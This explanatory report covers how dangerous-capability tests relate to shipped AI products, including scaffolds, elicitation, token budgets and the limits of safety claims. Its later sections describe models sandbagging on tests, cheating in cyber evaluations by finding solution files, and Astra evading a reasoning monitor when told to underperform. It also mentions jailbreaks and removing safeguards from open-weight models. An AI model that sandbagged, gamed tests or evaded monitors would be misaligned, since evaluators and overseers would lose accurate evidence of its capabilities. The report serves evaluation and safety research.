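# How much dangerous-capability test results should count when the shipped AI product differs from the system tested

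## The system that is tested and the product that ships

Dangerous-capability tests assess whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do serious harm, or do it unaided. They typically cover breaking into protected computer networks and making biological or chemical weapons. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and with what protections.

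Testers seldom work with exactly what customers will receive. They may give the model better tools, let it run for much longer, or use a version that complies with every request, because a test of the ordinary product could miss abilities that a determined user would find. These changes make an alarming result hard to interpret. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended server only with tools that no customer has. The company could fairly object that nobody can buy that system, though it would also be fair for a critic to reply that somebody will soon build it. How much the result should count in deciding whether to release the product depends on exactly how the tested system differed from it.

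### What a configuration contains

People often use the word "model" for both an AI program and the system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how it responds. A company can run the same weights in many systems at once.

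A configuration is a model together with its instructions, scaffold, tools, computing budget, safeguards and user access. The instructions are text that the developer puts before whatever the user types, and they can change the model's behavior considerably. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports separate results for the web product and for the version that other companies' software can call. The model refused far more harmful requests when its instructions included a refusal policy.

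A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or run copies of itself. Developers sometimes sell the choice of scaffold as a feature. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes one model with two modes, one of them single-agent. Tools are things like web search or a command line. The computing budget covers how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Safeguards are measures that stop harmful use or actions. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusing certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) or a limit on who may log in. User access determines who gets which combination of these components and what they may change in it.

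The deployed configuration is the one that a given group of users receives, and a single model can have several. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A planned version for selected biology researchers would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

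Anthropic described Mythos 5 at its launch as the world's strongest model at cybersecurity. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, but it made no progress in the company's hacking tests when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. Nobody in those runs tried to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, has an even wider range of uses. It powers the ChatGPT assistant and the coding agent Codex, and outside software can call it through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes its use in coding agents for the company's own staff.

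Changing one part of a configuration can change a test score substantially. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that require browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, excluding runs that a software fault may have spoiled. When failed runs were counted as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The scaffolds don't account for all of the difference, because the simplest of the three also had different tools.

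There is also no standard way to convert a score in one configuration into a score in another. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on one measure of behaviour from 0.42 to 2.00 but made no detectable difference to GPT-4o's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one scaffold lowered the rate at which one model avoided flattering the user by 16.8 points and raised another model's rate by 18.8 points. The paper recommends treating the model, prompt and scaffold together as the system being tested.

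*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly recommends that test reports record the system version, the environment, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the behaviour to a risk. Reports should also describe the elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test.

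### Three kinds of difference

Many differences between the tested system and the shipped product are additions that a user could make. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists common ones: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, a scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. A customer with API access can do most of this without asking anyone. It is less certain that a particular customer will, because people who might misuse a model vary widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can pay for. A claim that a user could make these additions therefore means little unless it specifies which user.

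Access-matched testing is an attempt to account for differences between the tested system and the shipped product. The tester picks which users or attackers to worry about and gives the model only the settings, tools and modifications those people could obtain.

Only the developer can make certain other additions. It can train the model further on tasks that resemble the test, connect it to unreleased in-house software, or use more computing power on one problem than any customer is allowed to buy. Results from such a setup should not be dismissed as artificial if the developer's own staff work with it every day, because it is then deployed within the company, though not to the public.

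Testers may also relax some of the safety controls that stay fully active in production, to see behaviour that the controls would otherwise suppress (Lu 2026, *Safe AI Evaluation*). A common method is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that testers do this because ordinary models often refuse questions about dangerous subjects, and a refusal gets the same score whether or not the model knew the answer.

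When testers have no helpful-only version, they can compute a refusal-adjusted score, which corrects for the questions the model declined. The simplest way is to count only the questions it attempted. A model that attempts 50 questions out of 100 and gets 40 right has a raw score of 40% and an adjusted score of 80%. The adjusted score could be too high, though, if the model declined the questions it would have got wrong.

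Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, showed that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in their willingness to help with dangerous requests. They gave four models chemistry questions mild enough not to set off safety filters, then reworked the questions into requests a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70 and 75% on the mild questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two would have looked equally risky if only their knowledge had been tested, and testing only refusals would have hidden how much o1 knew. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the research paper behind that work, argues for publishing both kinds of result. It also concedes that a test without safeguards only approximates the worst case, because testers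 can't be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under ordinary use or a weak test and its performance after strong elicitation. Knowing how much of a gap comes from each kind of difference is useful, but the boundaries between them shift. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, can give a user roughly what the tester got by switching a safeguard off. Thieves who steal a model's weights can retrain them. Sometimes the developer moves the boundary, as Anthropic did by selling Mythos 5 to approved customers. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the boundary between developer and user nearly disappears. Users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so they are limited mainly by their money, data and skill.

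### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

Most dangerous-capability testing happens inside the companies that build the models. Lu notes that independent teams may run their own tests, or review the developer's evidence and ask for more. The British government has the AI Security Institute, and the US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private specialists work on particular risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names SecureBio, FutureHouse and Faculty.ai as outside partners in such tests.

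The tests include exam-style questions, hands-on tasks such as attacking a practice network, and uplift studies, in which people attempt a job with and without the model. These tests can give quite different impressions of the same danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure.

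Developers usually publish their results in a system card (also called a model card), which is released with the model and describes its testing, safeguards and known weaknesses. Readers have to check which configuration each number belongs to, because configurations can differ even within one announcement. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes beside its hacking results that they reflect a restricted-access version, "not the default production configuration".

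How a company responds to the results depends largely on its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models of that family as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies use capability assessments in much the same way under all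 of these frameworks, to check for abilities named in advance and to inform the decisions that follow.

A signal is a test result suggesting that a model has a dangerous capability or tendency. A tendency is what a model is inclined to do in given circumstances, rather than what it is able to do, and testing for one has its own difficulties. An escalation is a stronger response to a signal. It can range from a retest, through new safeguards and restricted access, to a pause in development. Some developers also keep a safety margin, acting while a score is still some distance below the threshold, because better scaffolds and tools may raise the score after release.

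### An invented assistant

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a general-purpose assistant and has tested it on a set of hacking tasks. The company's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 60% of the tasks solved. The tasks use harmless practice targets and the assistant attempts every one, so refusals don't affect the scores.

| Configuration | What the model has to work with | Score |
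|---|---|---|
| As shipped | Standard instructions, basic tools, a short time limit | 20% |
| With what a skilled user could assemble | A freely available scaffold, public security tools, many paid attempts | 50% |
| With everything the developer can add | An in-house scaffold, further training on similar tasks, a computing budget that no customer can buy | 64% |

The 60% threshold, like the scores, is invented. Bowen and colleagues used the same figure to illustrate their scheme and called it arbitrary. Real thresholds are mostly described in words, and deciding which score counts as "High" takes judgement.

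The elicitation gap here is 44 points. A skilled user can close 30 of them, but only the developer can close the other 14. The assistant crosses the threshold only in the developer's configuration, which no customer will receive. In an access-matched test built around skilled users, it would score 50%, below the threshold. A company would still act on that score if it used a ten-point safety margin, but not if it had no margin.

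Deciding what to do about the 64% requires answering three questions. Did the model already have the ability, or did the extra training and equipment largely supply it? Will anyone, whether a customer, a thief or the company's own staff, reach that capability, and how soon? Which response is proportionate, given that a retest takes a few days and a pause could cause months of delay?

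## How evaluators draw out more than the product shows

The invented assistant solved 20% of its hacking tasks as shipped and 64% with everything its developer could add. Real evaluators raise a model's performance in much the same way. They start with easy changes to the prompt and, if they have access to the weights, finish by training the model further.

### From better prompts to retraining

Prompting takes the least effort. A tester might ask the model to reason step by step or show it a few solved examples. Testers usually give the model tools next, because a model without a command line can describe an attack but can't run it, read the error message and try again.

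A scaffold then organises the work. In the simplest common design, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also describes Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold that runs several copies of the model in parallel. Before each action, one copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a simple loop but can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps.

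A more elaborate scaffold doesn't guarantee a better result. METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It resampled the results many times to see how often each commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. METR wasn't surprised that the commercial tools had no clear advantage when working unsupervised, because people mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes.

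Some of the gap between scaffolds comes from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with up to 32 times the usual time limit, and most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared. A large scaffold gap like the one Starace found may therefore be smaller for a user willing to wait, although nobody has rerun those tests with more time.

Evaluators usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A long run can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. Evaluators may also allow several attempts at each task and keep the best one. Identifying the best attempt is easy in a hacking exercise, where a captured password proves success. For an open-ended question, a person or another model has to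 pick the best answer, and a poor choice loses the benefit of the extra attempts.

Extra attempts can also be bad value. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), giving the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 three attempts at every Terminal-Bench task raised its score by 4.8 percentage points but tripled the cost to about $92. A single run of a stronger commercial model cost $65 and scored higher. Better compaction cut the cost of Kimi's three attempts to $58.

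Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on a fairly small set of examples. Testers can train the model on good demonstrations of a task, or reward it for good answers. Developers use the same kind of training to produce helpful-only versions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to state whether the safeguards were on and to record any jailbreaks they tried.

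### METR's procedure for handling failures

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. One reason METR had for not testing the model exactly as it comes was that staff, thieves or ordinary users might add to it later. Another was that a developer could in principle train a model to fail the specific test tasks while leaving most of its underlying ability intact, and active elicitation makes this harder.

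The evaluators first bring the model up to a basic standard by fine-tuning it to follow instructions, use tools and act on its own over many steps, and by giving it the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks. If the evaluators have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

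The evaluators then practise on a development set of tasks, which they may study as closely as they like. After each round, they work out why the model failed and sort the failures by how easily more elicitation would fix them. The final score comes from a separate test set.

| Type of failure | Example | During development | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix works on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
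| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to remove it with training or a better scaffold | Normally leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix for this task could do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the model or scaffold, or decide to patch such cases | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluators decided on patching |

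Evaluators finish development when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may stop after tackling the five biggest.

How evaluators classify failures can decide whether a system reaches a danger threshold. Suppose the invented assistant, in the setup a skilled user could assemble, failed 50 of 100 tasks. If the evaluators judged ten of those failures spurious and counted them as successes, its score would rise from 50% to 60%, the company's danger threshold. Fixing what caused those ten failures and rerunning the tasks might give a lower score, because the assistant could still fail some of them for real reasons. METR allows either method.

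METR asks for a written explanation of each failed run, which a third party can check against the transcripts. The evaluators also look for red flags such as erratic scores. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one task could mean that the task is ambiguous or that something keeps crashing. If the total score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or rerun some of the tests, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model first to see whether the result looks reasonable.

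The evaluators finish with a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They also declare that any safety margin is sufficient, meaning that their projection won't significantly underestimate what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time.

The declaration about easy improvements means only that the evaluators know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find one within a week. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat the evaluators' score, and somebody would compare the projection with what the model turned out to do.

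METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". They came from its experience of which failures had been easy to fix. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure behave as described.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own checklist, which focuses more on experimental design. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. The institute still calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

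### How large the gap has been

METR (2024) tried to measure how much this kind of work adds by testing GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including coding, web research and some simple hacking. The raw model, after only its first large training run, solved about 5% of them in a basic scaffold. OpenAI then gave it post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

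METR's own improvements raised the score by only another 8 points, to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR gave the model better prompts and more tools, and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. It concluded tentatively that a competently post-trained model is hard to improve dramatically. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, and the tasks were not specifically dangerous. The 26-point figure could also be too high, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get the raw model to perform well.

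Published research from the same period suggested larger gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these by estimating how much extra computing power in training would have given the same benefit. If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well, once enhanced, as an ordinary model trained with a larger amount C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

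One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved performance more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, though running the improved system sometimes took 100 times as much as before.

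Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had limited confidence in the individual estimates. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the computing, because more training tends to help with everything. The contrast with METR's 8 points is probably partly due to different starting points, since several of the enhancements in the review were applied to models with little post-training, while METR built on OpenAI's post-training.

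Newer models can make use of much larger token budgets. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, extra tokens had stopped helping by 500,000 per task. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and the security firm Irregular tested models from November 2025 and earlier on private hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI allowed, let the models solve an additional 8% or so of its tasks. The newer models gained more from the larger budgets than the older ones did.

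A run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Many customers could pay that. So resources that only a developer has can't explain this part of the elicitation gap, unless the product limits how long a customer can run it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, expresses the effect as a change in time horizons. For frontier models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

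The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, AISI said the longest task in its suite of narrow hacking tasks was 12 hours long, so the estimate seems to go beyond anything in the suite. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so for models this strong, a lack of harder tasks may hide more ability than a small token budget does.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the kind of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, all in the same simple scaffold. They let each run continue well past the usual limit and also examined the effect of splitting the largest budget among ten independent attempts.

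| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting the largest budget ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
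| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. HealthBench answers aren't simply right or wrong, so success there meant scoring above the median answer. But a real patient with ten answers would still have to work out which one to trust. The newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly better with one long run.

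The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the table counts only improvement beyond the largest token budget in published Terminal-Bench results. Those budgets range from roughly 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who used a budget near the bottom of the published range would miss most of that gain.

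Feedback made a large difference on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, such as whether a program runs. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's advice in a biology lab may wait days to find out, so the 25.2-point gain is a poorer guide to biological risk.

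Academic papers often use much weaker elicitation than this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 papers and analysed 18,574 that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median shortfall was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general capability index. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

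The size of the shortfall is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so the audit had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested models with an index score, the median shortfall was about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model or stronger elicitation. Their audit covers ordinary applications, and companies' own dangerous-capability tests may be much more thorough. Still, anyone who cites an academic paper as evidence that "AI" can't do something dangerous should check which model it tested and with what settings.

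### Models built to hide an ability

None of these measurements show how much ability the testers missed, because nobody knew the models' true limits. Researchers can get around this by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have. A password-locked model, for example, performs a task well only when the prompt contains a certain password. Testers without the password try to recover the ability, and they can compare their result with the model's score when the password is given.

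*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore a model's hidden performance, even when all the demonstrations came from a narrow area. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. This often worked too, but less reliably. This lower reliability matters for dangerous subjects, where good demonstrations may be hard to get or too hazardous to write down.

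These models are designed so that a tester is very unlikely to find a prompt that unlocks them. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product could miss an ability that the developer would recover with a little training. Weak results from an outside test are more reassuring if the evaluator could also fine-tune the model.

A real model might be harder to unlock. In a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of researchers tried to identify which models had been trained to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Training-based elicitation again worked well, but the paper cautions that a password lock may be easier to break than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or from its reasoning about its situation. The study used only ten models and one detection team. Several methods that examine a model's internal workings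 looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging.

METR's guidelines suggest a related, optional check on the evaluators themselves. Evaluators can run their whole procedure on a password-locked model and see whether the lock changes the final score. If it does, their elicitation isn't strong enough to overcome a model's tendency to hold back.

### Where elicitation breaks down

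Evaluators can tune a prompt or scaffold so closely to the development tasks that the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. METR's warning sign for this problem, called overfitting, is a development score well above the test score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside two to five tasks for informal exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final tasks while tuning.

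That protection makes the final score less precise because it leaves fewer tasks to score. AISI's hacking data in the study by McFadyen and colleagues covered 71 tasks. If an evaluator kept 20 to 30% of them for the final score, it would include only 14 to 21 tasks, and each would count for 5 to 7 percentage points. Two lucky results could then use up most of a company's ten-point safety margin.

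Stronger elicitation can also produce successes that aren't genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may, for instance, search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. Longer runs probably give it more chances to do so. Evaluators need to catch such cases, but a developer that wants a low score also has a reason to explain away real successes. METR's rule is that concluding a model memorised a task requires specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, and that a high score alone is not enough.

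The compute required also limits how much evaluators can draw out. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, which works out to roughly 5 points per doubling. At that rate, another 5 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt, and 5 more would take 200 million.

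Harder tasks also need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that work a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If the budget is too small, agents fail the longest tasks first, and those may include the attacks evaluators most want to know about. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, but it is still unclear whether this can be done reliably.

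Fine-tuning can fail even when evaluators have the resources for it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some ordinary reasons. A model might do best with strategies that no human would think to demonstrate, so training it to imitate people would hold it back. It might also need more examples than the evaluators have. As a result, a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that the ability is absent, an imbalance that Grey and Segerie (2025) describe in *Safety by Measurement*.

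Improvements that nobody has invented yet are the hardest to allow for. Redwood Research warns that training and scaffolding methods might improve radically after a developer has released a model's weights. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, and people who have them can apply each new method as it appears. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin for this reason.

The right size for the margin is hard to know. Past experience helps only if new models respond to elicitation as earlier ones did, and newer models have responded differently to larger token budgets. GPT-4 levelled off early in METR's experiment, while all ten models in AISI's hacking data were still improving at 50 million tokens. A developer would need to measure the gap again for each new model, and whenever a much better scaffold or training method appears.

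## What a test score supports

The hypothetical assistant solved 64% of its hacking tasks when its developer added everything it could. If those successes were genuine, that combination of model, scaffold, training and computing budget can do those tasks. The 36% it failed are harder to interpret, because the assistant may lack the ability or the evaluators may have missed a technique that would have elicited it. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

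A score from strong elicitation is a lower bound, meaning the model can do at least this much in that setup. Tests mostly produce lower bounds, but safety claims usually need an upper bound, a level the model can't exceed however anyone uses it.

### How much a failed test proves

A test that finds no harmful answers still provides some evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and a tester tries 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is about 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower rate. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200,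 a clean result would cut those odds by a factor of nearly 14.

Clean test results are good evidence against common problems but poor evidence against rare ones. If a problem causes harm in fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that the system has it.

Those figures concern how often a model misbehaves. When the question is whether it can do a task at all, the elicitation's chance of working matters more. Kaur's general formula covers this too. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a success if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it produces one if the model is not. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one failure cuts the odds to a ninth. With much weaker elicitation, where q₁ is 0.2 and q₀ is still 0.1, it cuts them by only about 11%.

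Nobody knows q₁ for an ability that no one has seen. Experiments with password-locked models give a rough estimate, but only for abilities that researchers hid on purpose. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because the formula assumes roughly independent trials, and a blind spot in the procedure affects every run.

### Bounding people and bounding surprises

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model might do if something it encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. In both cases, the developer replaces the person or model it can't predict with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the stand-in achieves.

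A red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for human adversaries. The argument works if the red team has at least as much labour and skill as the people it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger than the whole pool of lone-wolf terrorists and more skilled person for person. The argument also assumes that conditions stay fixed, so the developer has to repeat the exercise as scaffolds and training methods improve. No red team can bound the future uses of an open-weight model, because it would have to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

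The hypothetical assistant's 50% score was meant as an upper bound on what skilled users could get it to do. That bound holds only if the evaluators were at least as good as those users at drawing out its capabilities.

Unforeseen inputs are harder, because the developer must also rule out that the model performed below its ability during the test. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, but the developer then needs a reasonably complete list of reasons the model might underperform. Redwood's list includes sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating humans where another strategy would work better. Helpful-only training should remove the causes that affect many kinds of task, as an aversion to harm probably does. The developer must then argue that narrowly targeted underperformance, such as sandbagging on only the most important tests, is unlikely.

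The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The developer assumes that a model that would hold back in the final test would also hold back in training, and that training would penalise this behaviour and remove it. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. The model might hold back on only one of them, such as the task of secretly colluding with other AI systems. If that task is used only for testing, training can't penalise the model for holding back on it.

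When Redwood wrote its analysis, it thought models could barely reason in this deceptive way and probably couldn't do so reliably. That is no longer a safe assumption. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

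Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back on its real capability tests. But a developer can no longer argue that such a model is incapable of sandbagging. To argue that the model didn't sandbag, the developer would need other evidence, such as scores that fit the trend from earlier models, or a pattern of failing hard problems more often than easy ones.

### Can a lower bound show that a model is safe?

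OpenAI calls its test results for Astra a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal greater capability. It concludes that it does not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, because the model scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level. Critics of evaluation-based safety claims object to drawing this kind of conclusion from low scores.

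*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a low score supports a claim of safety only if the developer can justify three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails the test tasks couldn't cause that harm some other way. The third is that the elicitation was adequate.

Barnett and Thiergart think the last assumption, that evaluators can draw out enough of a model's capabilities, may be justifiable for misuse, because evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. When the risk is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have done this. They want regulators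 to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar criticism to a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that its model lacked basic situational awareness and highly skilled stealth. According to one counter-case in the review, the tests measure behaviour on specific tasks, but the claim is that the model lacks an internal capability. The counter-case includes an argument, based on experience in other safety-critical industries, that black-box behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

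Redwood accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin allows for the imprecision, and recommends that developers retest as conditions change. Retesting helps most while the model runs only on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still tighten the safeguards.

Margins and retests work less well against concealment. A ten-point margin can make up for a slightly weak scaffold, but not for a model that scored 20% because it was holding back. A developer worried about that needs protections that don't depend on the score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that partly reuses DeepMind's argument. One open problem it lists, and rates high, is that scaffolding, tools and memory might add stealth capabilities that the evaluated model lacked. It considers many such gaps less serious in this safety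 case than in an argument based on inability alone, because the case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards.

### Sixty questions about laboratory work

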